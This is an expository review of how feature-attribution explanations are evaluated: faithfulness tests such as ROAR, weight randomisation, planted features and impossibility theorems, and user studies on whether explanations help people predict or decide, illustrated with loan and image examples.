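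ROAR has its own weakness, because the retrained model is not the model that the attribution explains. Suppose a lender's model uses total debt and ignores monthly repayments, although the two columns are nearly identical. A correct attribution gives all the credit to total debt. When that column is removed, the retrained model uses repayments instead, accuracy hardly changes, and the correct attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundancy can have this effect, and they test many levels of removal, hoping to see accuracy drop suddenly once all the copies are gone. In the terms Chen and colleagues used for Shapley values, ROAR tests whether a ranking is true to the data more than whether it is true to the model. A poor result for Integrated Gradients therefore shows that other pixels could replace the ones it ranked highest, but not that the original classifier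 ignored them.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a different objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed attribution maps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores often improved. They trace this to a bias toward blurry maps, which they found on three image collections and also in ROAD, a variant of the test. The bias probably arises because a blurry map removes a whole patch, whereas a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a retrained model can infer the missing ones. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, so part of that success may be due to the shape of the maps.

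ROAR also takes a lot of computation. The original study required 540 altered data sets and five trained models for most of them. A practitioner who only has access to someone else's model can't run it.

### Randomising the model's weights

Another test, which takes much less computation, detects methods whose output depends little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compute a map for a trained network, then replace the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the top layer down, until nothing the network learned is left. After each replacement, they recompute the map and measure how similar it is to the original. A method passes if its map changes a great deal, because a map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned.

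A second version of the test uses a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about the images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from Guided Backprop, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without a model or training data. People had found the maps plausible because the outlines fell on the object, even though the maps were not faithful to the model.

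Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the top layers were randomized, the ranking of the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ranking, so the scores did depend on the weights. But the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the map whatever the slopes are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

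Passing this test proves little. For the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a faulty program that reported the two weights in the wrong order would pass, since its output changes whenever the weights do. Failing may also prove little, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to identify one or the other. On these tasks Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, there is little else for a map to highlight. The original result is still a good reason not to trust a Guided Backprop map of an ordinary photograph, but it does not show that the method ignores the model in every case.

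### Planting a feature with a known answer

The digits and shapes are an example of another kind of test, in which the researcher builds a case where the right answer is known. The researcher adds a feature that determines the output, confirms that the model has come to rely on it, and checks whether it gets the largest score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did something similar when they hid malicious instructions in documents. The confirmation step is easy to forget, but it matters because a network can reach the right label using other features, and then an attribution that ignores the planted feature is correct. A method that misses a planted feature that the model relies on has failed on an easy case, but a method that finds it may still miss subtler features that a model picks up from real data.

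Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, combined planted features with direct changes to a language model's internal signals. They applied a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal signals into thousands of separate features, to the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained a small classifier on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and computed Shapley values to explain its output. They then adjusted 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how the logit of "wonderful" changed relative to that of "awful".

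| Correlation over 116 internal features | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of Shapley value with size of effect | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Signed Shapley value with direction of effect | −0.05 | −0.16 |

The correlations in the first row are modest but statistically significant, and those in the second are not significant. The scores gave some indication of which internal features mattered, but not of whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The linear classifier's raw weights, by contrast, correlated with direction (0.41) but not significantly with size. A test that measures only size can therefore pass a method that gets the signs wrong, which would be a serious mistake in a list of reasons for refusing a loan.

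These Shapley values were averages over many reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared averages with scores computed separately for each sentence, and found that the separate scores matched the direction of the effect better, though still weakly. Among the internal features active in a sentence, the separate scores had an average correlation with the direction of the effect of about 0.1 for both classifiers, compared with −0.3 and −0.4 for the averages.

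For the planted test, they edited 100 sentences in each of two ways and measured the probability that an internal feature changed by the edit would get a higher score than an unchanged one, with 0.5 being chance. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, the Shapley values scored 0.79. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the Shapley values scored 0.52, although GPT-2's output had moved in the expected direction in 77% of those cases. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many internal features. If this holds more widely, attributions will be poor at explaining outputs caused by something missing, even though people often cite omissions as causes.

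The study's negative results are hard to generalise because GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards and the researchers examined only one layer and one task. More importantly, the Shapley values explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. The scores might have been accurate about the classifier but wrong about GPT-2 because the two use the same signals differently.

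### When methods disagree

Someone with no time for these tests may run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They were concerned when methods differed on the top five or ten features, their order or their signs, which are the parts of an attribution that a short explanation would keep. Differences in the numbers rarely bothered them, since 24 considered numbers from different methods incomparable.

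The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets, using measures built from those answers. One measure, rank agreement, is the share of the top k features that hold the same position in both lists.

- **Tables:** On data about 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some of the cases. Disagreement was stronger on a credit data set with 20 features.
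- **Text:** For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- **Images:** LIME and KernelSHAP, scoring whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, scoring single pixels, had one of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because the gradient and gradient times input can both be right and still rank the features differently, as the example of the two investments showed. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. Krishna and colleagues count every mismatch as disagreement, so their figures don't distinguish methods that contradict each other from methods that measure different things. The data scientists, however, were using the methods as though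 they all measured the same thing.

A second group of 25 people, from universities and companies, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

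Agreement between methods is no better a guide to whether an attribution is true. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more closely than any of them did with the measured effects. Methods that share a baseline and a formula can share their errors. This is also a reason for caution about *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. That would spare users some confusion, but they would still have to test whether the agreed explanation was true.

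Even a single attribution method can rank features differently after a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the argument. Among equally accurate models, one may rely mainly on total debt and another on monthly repayments. Faithful rankings must put these two features in opposite orders for the two models, so any single ranking used for both must be wrong about one of them unless it declares a tie. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore give identical applicants different main reasons without any error in the attribution.

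### A limit on what complete and linear methods can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what someone can learn about a model's behaviour near an input by looking only at the attribution. For instance, would a slightly higher income raise or lower this applicant's score? Let feature j move up to a distance δ from its present value xⱼ, and let g₀ and g₁ be two ways the output might behave as it does so, such as rising and falling. The theorem has three hypotheses:

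- **The method:** It satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and the usual Shapley values do. Linearity here only has to hold for models that add up a separate function of each feature, where each feature's score must depend on its own function alone.
- **The baseline:** The feature can vary continuously around xⱼ, and the baseline has some probability of lying outside the interval from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. One training example outside it is enough.
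- **The models:** The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the interval and continue in any combination of two straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, and linear models do not.

The conclusion concerns any rule for deciding between g₀ and g₁ from the attribution. Let the rule's specificity be its guaranteed chance of accepting g₀ when g₀ is true, and its sensitivity the guaranteed chance of detecting g₁ when g₁ is true. Both are worst cases over all models in the class. Then

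specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves ½ for each, which already meets this limit. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

Three functions of a single feature show why. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from x = 1 |
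|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| max(x, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

The first two models have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways near the input. The first and third have different attributions, even though they behave identically wherever x > ½. Reading a score of 1 as "more of this would help" is right for the first model but wrong for the second, and reading a score of 0 as "this makes no difference" is wrong for the third.

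The general proof applies the same idea to a model that depends only on feature j. Linearity and completeness give every other feature a score of zero, so feature j's score is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. The model's behaviour near x determines the output at x but not the baseline average, because the function can bend up or down further away. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any score. In particular, a model that rises near x and one that falls near x can have the same score, so no rule that uses only the score can tell them apart.

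The theorem shows only that the scores cannot settle questions about changing the feature, not that the axioms contradict one another or that the scores are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, by contrast, reliably answers questions about small enough changes.

The functions in the proof are worst cases and may not be typical of real networks. For the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, x = 1 and a suitable baseline, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested whether attributions could be used to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed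 close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method performed close to chance on images, where the features were single pixels.

Their remedy is to put the question to the model directly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, they sample values of the feature near its present one, run the model on each, and see whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount ε. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, the chance of detecting a real effect with n runs is at least

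1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when features may matter in combination. For ten pixels that might form a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs. That is practical for a small classifier, but testing all the pixels of a photograph would be impractical. This growth is hardly an obstacle for a loan model, since an applicant who asks whether paying off 5,000 of debt would have changed the decision needs only one run of the model with the debt reduced by that amount.

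### An order of tests for a practitioner

All these tests assume an honest model. Sarpong and Commey report that someone who controls a model can alter its attributions almost at will while barely changing its predictions. For a practitioner who trusts the model's source, a sensible order starts with the tests that cost least:

1. State the question as a change to the input. If a few runs of the model can answer it, run them and leave the attribution out.
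2. Repeat the calculation with a new random seed, and check that the scores add up to the right total if the method promises this.
3. Randomise the model's weights and reject any method whose scores hardly change.
4. Plant a feature, confirm that the model uses it, and check both the size and the sign of its score.
5. On real cases, run deletion and sufficiency tests with two different ways of removing features. Compare the results with random scores that keep the same number of features, and use explanations as short as the ones people will read.
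6. Retrain the model without the top features only if the question is what information the data contain.

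## Testing whether an attribution helps the person who reads it

An attribution can pass every test of faithfulness and still be of no use to its reader. To find out whether it helps, researchers measure three things, which people easily confuse:

- **Preference:** which explanation people say they like, trust or understand.
- **Prediction:** whether people can work out what the model will do with an input whose output they have not seen.
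- **Decision:** whether people do a task better with the explanation, such as judging when to accept the model's output.

A refused loan applicant might find a table of scores clear and convincing but still not know whether less debt would have led to approval. Another might predict the model's decisions perfectly but still choose badly between paying off debt and applying to a different lender.

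### What people say they prefer

Ratings are the easiest of the three to collect, and they do not consistently favour short explanations. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, showed 100 people the routes a robot had planned across 10-by-10 grid maps. The full explanation listed every move. The selective one listed only the moves at critical points, where the robot's best and worst options led to clearly different results, and added that its other choices made no difference. The full list was preferred by 57.7% of participants and the selective one by 26.3%. Participants also rated the selective list lower for understanding and trust, although they spent less time on it. Adding a reason to a move, such as "because it leads to the shortest route", raised both ratings.

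This experiment did not test attributions, and a route differs from a list of causes. Someone following a robot across a map may want to know every turn. In one example, the full list had seven moves and the selective list had four, so the shorter version saved little reading. The result is still evidence against assuming that people will prefer an explanation because it leaves things out.

Contrastive explanations did slightly better than ordinary attributions in an experiment with photographs of faces. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) explained a classifier that labels a face as young or old, male or female, and smiling or not. Their explanations have two parts. The first is a picture showing a few patches of the photograph that are enough on their own for the classifier to give the same label. The second is a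 written description of what the photograph would need to get a different label. For example, the classifier labels one face "not smiling" because it lacks high cheekbones.

Luss and colleagues ran two surveys, each with 100 people who worked in information technology, and asked how useful their contrastive explanations were compared with LIME and Grad-CAM. They limited LIME to the same number of patches as their own picture so that length wouldn't count against it. The contrastive explanation was rated slightly more useful. When people rated its two parts separately, the advantage came mainly from the sentence about what was missing, while the picture did about as well as Grad-CAM.

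The sentence was also the only explanation in words, so people may have liked it because they did not have to interpret a picture. Comparing it with LIME's result written as a sentence would have tested this. The sentence did have an advantage over a heatmap because it could cite something absent from the photograph.

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, found that preferences depend on the decision and the person. They analysed answers that 698 people gave in 2022. Each person read about one of six automated decisions, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a driving app's prediction of a late arrival, and then ranked six explanations of it:

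| Explanation | What it compares the person with | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | All the causes |
| Counterfactual | A hypothetical version of the same person | Short |
| Contrast with others | Someone who had the opposite outcome | Short |
| Contrast over time | The same person's earlier situation | Short |
| Similar case, brief | Someone who had the same outcome | Short |
| Similar case, detailed | Someone who had the same outcome | All the causes |

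Over all six decisions, people ranked the complete explanation first for trust, usefulness, understandability, sufficiency and overall preference. But for the refused loan, they most often favoured the counterfactual, which told them what would have got them the loan, and the contrast with someone who had got one. For the late arrival, a comparison with an earlier journey that had gone well did about as well as the complete explanation.

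People found it easier to pick out the important information in the short explanations, but they said the complete one helped them most to understand the decision. No single contrast suits everyone, because in their comments some people objected to any comparison with others, while some wanted to hear about people like themselves. A few distrusted any mention of their age, sex or marital status.

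The contrastive explanations in this study were all short, so the rankings don't show whether participants liked the contrast or the brevity. The researchers also wrote the scenarios themselves and treated every explanation as accurate. Some participants chose an explanation because it mentioned a factor they already believed mattered, such as income for a loan. This preference for plausibility would be just as strong if the lender's model ignored income.

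For a refused loan, these rankings support telling the applicant what would have changed the result, but they give less reason to withhold the full list. Along with Winikoff's mixed results for the pancake robot and the rescue drone, they suggest offering a contrastive explanation first and the complete explanation on request.

### Whether people can predict the model

Someone who understands why a model gave an output should be able to predict what it will do next. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) takes its title from this idea and proposes a way to evaluate explanations with people. The idea is hard to test because an explanation can reveal the output a person is supposed to predict. LIME, for instance, normally reports the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees a LIME explanation of an input does not need to predict the model's output for that input.

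Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that avoid this problem. In the first, participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, and then predict the outputs for new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the second, participants see an input, its output and an altered version of the input. They predict the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

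Hase and Bansal also made sure the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise participants could have done well by working out the correct answer and assuming the model would agree. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they made 2,166 predictions in all. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

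| Explanation | Text: rating (1 to 7) | Text: change in accuracy | Table: rating (1 to 7) | Table: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.8 | +1.0 | 5.4 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | 3.9 | +1.7 | 5.0 | +5.0 |
| Similar example | 4.5 | +3.7 | 4.2 | +1.7 |
| Steps to a different output | 3.9 | −1.9 | 4.6 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | 4.5 | +3.8 | 5.1 | +0.3 |

The changes are in percentage points, from an average starting accuracy of 62.7% for text and 70.7% for tabular data. Only LIME's gain on tabular data is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. Even that result needs some caution, because if no method had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would look this strong about 13% of the time.

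LIME also had the highest rating for text, where it barely changed accuracy. The combined explanation contained the most information and had high ratings for both models, but it added almost nothing to accuracy on the tabular data. Hase and Bansal checked whether people predicted more accurately with the explanations they rated higher, and found no evidence that they did. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest relationship is still possible, but practitioners cannot assume that people know which explanations are helping them.

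In one example, the model judged a sentence praising a "bittersweet" film to be positive, but switched to negative when the researchers changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and replaced two other words. After participants read explanations of the original output, only 7 of their 13 answers about the edited sentence were correct. LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, alongside a constant of 0.91, so participants could not tell from the list that changing these words would reverse the output. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish factors that are sufficient for an output from those that are necessary for it.

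There is little evidence that contrast improves prediction. In Yin and Neubig's experiment, naming a foil added only about 1.5 percentage points to students' accuracy in guessing GPT-2's preferred word. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) tested a different kind of contrastive explanation, which rewrites a news headline just enough to change the category a classifier gives it. In one example, replacing "technologies" with "jobs" moved a headline from science and technology to business. The method, CAT, also lists the topics that the change added or removed.

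In two studies with 75 participants in total, people identified the classifier's category for the original headline more accurately with CAT than with two earlier rewriting methods. Chemmengath and colleagues did not compare CAT with an attribution or with no explanation. People can often guess a headline's category just by reading it, so the results show that CAT works better than the other two methods, but not how much any of them helps beyond reading the headline alone.

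### Whether people decide better

In a decision test, people have to judge whether the model is right, and they may know things that the model does not. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 people photographs along with an image classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. Some people saw nothing more. Others also saw one of four aids:

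- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the classifier's score;
- a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object and knows nothing about the classifier;
- the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

The researchers had also tried the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values in a pilot study, and dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

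| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For everyday photographs, the similar examples were significantly better than Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. For dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar examples made people significantly less accurate than no explanation. The researchers chose many difficult cases, and the classifier had mislabelled about two-thirds of the photographs. A person who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group judging dogs.

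Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on an ordinary mix of photographs, excluding those they had altered to fool the classifier. A simple rule that accepted the label whenever the confidence was high enough was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and people with a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. The heatmap made without using the classifier also helped, so part of the benefit may come from directing people's attention to the object, which does not require any information about why the classifier chose its label.

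The heatmaps gave people little help with the dog images because they often covered much of the animal without showing what distinguished its breed. A loan applicant would have the same trouble with an explanation that highlighted "finances". A map of the difference between two breeds' logits might have helped more, but the experiment did not include one.

In a smaller test with machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, while the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7%. Even people familiar with the method did not do better with heatmaps than with examples. Automatic scores also did not identify the helpful maps. The overlap between a heatmap and a hand-drawn box around the object had a correlation of at most 0.22 with people's accuracy.

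These 2021 results concern a small classifier, ResNet-34, and do not show that attributions are useless. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which attributions helped people judge film reviews, spot fake reviews and predict dangerously low oxygen levels in patients. The benefit seems to depend on whether people know enough about the subject to use the attributions.

### An experiment on selecting the reasons

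Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested selectivity on attributions directly in *Selective Explanations*. Their participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a classifier that was right 85.2% of the time. The ordinary explanation highlighted the ten words with the largest LIME scores. The selective explanation greyed out the ones that people would consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "to", and left words such as "masterpiece" and "annoying" highlighted.

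To decide which words to grey out, the researchers asked people about the words in ten sample reviews. They then trained a small model on the answers to predict which words in a new review people would consider relevant. The selection depended on what people thought should matter rather than on which scores were largest.

The first experiment had 118 participants. One group saw ordinary explanations. Of the other two, one wrote down important words and the other criticised the words that LIME had highlighted, and both then saw explanations tailored to their answers. Both of these groups found the classifier more useful than the first group did, but found the work more mentally demanding. Their decisions were not significantly better, and those who had written down their own words did slightly worse. They had supplied only 11 different words on average, most of them positive, while those who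 criticised LIME's words had approved 52.

Lai and colleagues noticed that everyone had judged the same 20 reviews and that two of these accounted for many of the mistakes. So in a second experiment, with 161 participants, they drew different reviews at random for some of the groups. They also used the combined answers of earlier participants to select what the explanations showed, so nobody in the second experiment had to give input. The classifier correctly classified half of the reviews that each person saw.

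| Randomly drawn reviews | Ordinary explanation | Selective explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with the classifier when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreed with the classifier when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The last row follows from Lai and colleagues' other figures. Almost all of the improvement came from people rejecting wrong outputs more often, which is what an explanation for a decision-maker should achieve. The gain would be smaller in normal use, because the classifier makes fewer mistakes there. If people behaved the same way when 85.2% of the outputs were right, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

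The result is promising but fragile. Two other groups in the same experiment judged the original 20 reviews, and selective explanations did not significantly improve their decisions, which were if anything slightly worse. The choice of 20 reviews was enough to hide the effect, and a different choice might exaggerate it.

The experiment also does not show why selection helped. When the classifier was wrong, selection raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%, so people may simply have followed the colours. Since the selection used human knowledge of which words express an opinion, highlighting such words without consulting the classifier might have worked equally well. Lai and colleagues had no group that saw this kind of highlighting, and none that saw the classifier's output without an explanation. We therefore know that selective explanations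 worked better than ordinary ones on the random reviews, but not whether they worked better than no explanation.

Relevance is only one basis for selecting reasons. Lai and colleagues suggest choosing surprising features for a developer looking for faults, and changeable ones for an applicant who wants a loan next time, but they did not test either. Choosing surprising features would nearly reverse the selection in their experiment, because a developer needs to see that the classifier relied on the words "this" and "to".

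### Why a convincing explanation can raise trust in a wrong output

People assume that whoever gives them an explanation meant to tell them something. If a colleague underlines three words in an applicant's letter, the reader assumes the colleague considered those words good evidence for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg warn in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that people make the same assumption about words a program highlights. They distinguish causal attribution, which identifies what led to the model's output, from social attribution, in which people interpret that information as they would human behaviour.

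Highlighting can be accurate without helping the reader understand how a program reached its output. Imagine a program in two parts. The first part selects one word from a film review, and the second part uses only that word to classify the review as positive or negative. During training, the first part could learn to select "the" for every positive review and "a" for every negative one. Highlighting the selected word is faithful in a narrow sense, because the second part used nothing else. But the first part had already classified the review, using words that the highlighting doesn't show. With a less obvious code, such as always selecting a pleasant adjective for a positive review, readers would have no reason to suspect that other words had determined the result.

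Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for "aligned faithfulness". *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) quotes their definition, which requires an explanation to be faithful and to match the intent that people will read into it. The same paper warns that designing for social attribution can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing how the program reaches its decision, so that the purpose people read into the highlights is closer to the truth, and presenting the highlights as contrastive explanations.

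In their review of earlier experiments, Lai and colleagues report that explanations have often made people more likely to follow a model when it is wrong. The usual account is that checking an explanation takes effort, and people who lack the motivation or ability to do it fall back on the rule of thumb that a system able to explain itself is probably trustworthy. Nguyen and colleagues altered photographs of dogs to fool the classifier, and also found that adding a heatmap or similar photographs tended to make people accept more of the wrong labels.

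Some simple arithmetic shows when this trust is a mistake. A convincing explanation is evidence that an output is right only if right outputs get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. If a is the share of right outputs with a convincing explanation and b is the share of wrong ones, then

odds of being right, given a convincing explanation = (odds of being right) × a/b

Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, and its unedited explanations are convincing for 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the output is right from 85% to about 93%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to about 49%. If the developer then shortens every explanation to the three features that look most sensible, nearly every explanation becomes convincing, whether the output is right or wrong, because a list of fifty features nearly always contains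 three sensible ones. The chance that an output with a convincing explanation is right falls back to about 85%, but a reader who learned from the unedited explanations will still put it at about 93%.

Shortening does not always have this effect. Lai and colleagues' second experiment kept relevant words on both sides of the question, so the explanations of wrong outputs became less convincing, and people relied on those outputs less. Keeping only the words that supported the classifier's output would have removed the evidence against it. Similarly, an applicant who asks the lender about a refusal needs the reasons that counted against the application, but a loan officer who has to check the refusal also needs the strongest reasons in the application's favour and any that look odd.

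### How to run a small test

A practitioner who wants to know whether an explanation helps can adapt Hase and Bansal's design. A lender might proceed as follows:

1. Decide what readers need to predict. For loan officers, it may be the model's decisions about new applicants. For applicants, it is more likely to be what would happen if they changed something, such as their debt.
2. For each participant, draw 16 cases at random to explain and 32 different cases to test. Balance the test cases so that always guessing "refused", or guessing what the model *ought* to decide, would be right only half of the time.
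3. Have everyone study the 16 cases with the model's decisions but no explanations, and then predict the 32 test cases. Do not tell them which predictions were right.
4. Divide the participants into groups at random and have them study the 16 cases again. One group sees the full attribution, one sees the short explanation, and one sees no explanation. A further group could see scores shuffled among the features, to check that the content of the explanation matters.
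5. Have everyone predict the same 32 cases again, and only then ask how helpful the explanation was.
6. Subtract the improvement of the group without explanations from that of each other group.

The group without explanations is an addition to Hase and Bansal's first test. Everyone in that test saw explanations on their second look at the examples, so some of the gain could have come from practice. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78% with the short explanation and from 70% to 75% without one, the explanation accounts for 3 of the 8 points.

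If people will use the explanation to decide whether to accept the model's outputs, the lender should also test them on that task and report separately how often they accept right outputs and wrong ones. When the model is usually right, an average of the two can hide the harm an explanation does, because people who accept every output still score well.

A small test can detect only large effects. With 20 people in each group and 32 predictions per person before and after, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points from chance alone. That is small enough to detect a gain as large as LIME's 11 points on tabular data. To reduce the margin to 1.5 points, about the size of the benefit Yin and Neubig found from naming a foil, the lender would need around 450 people in each group.
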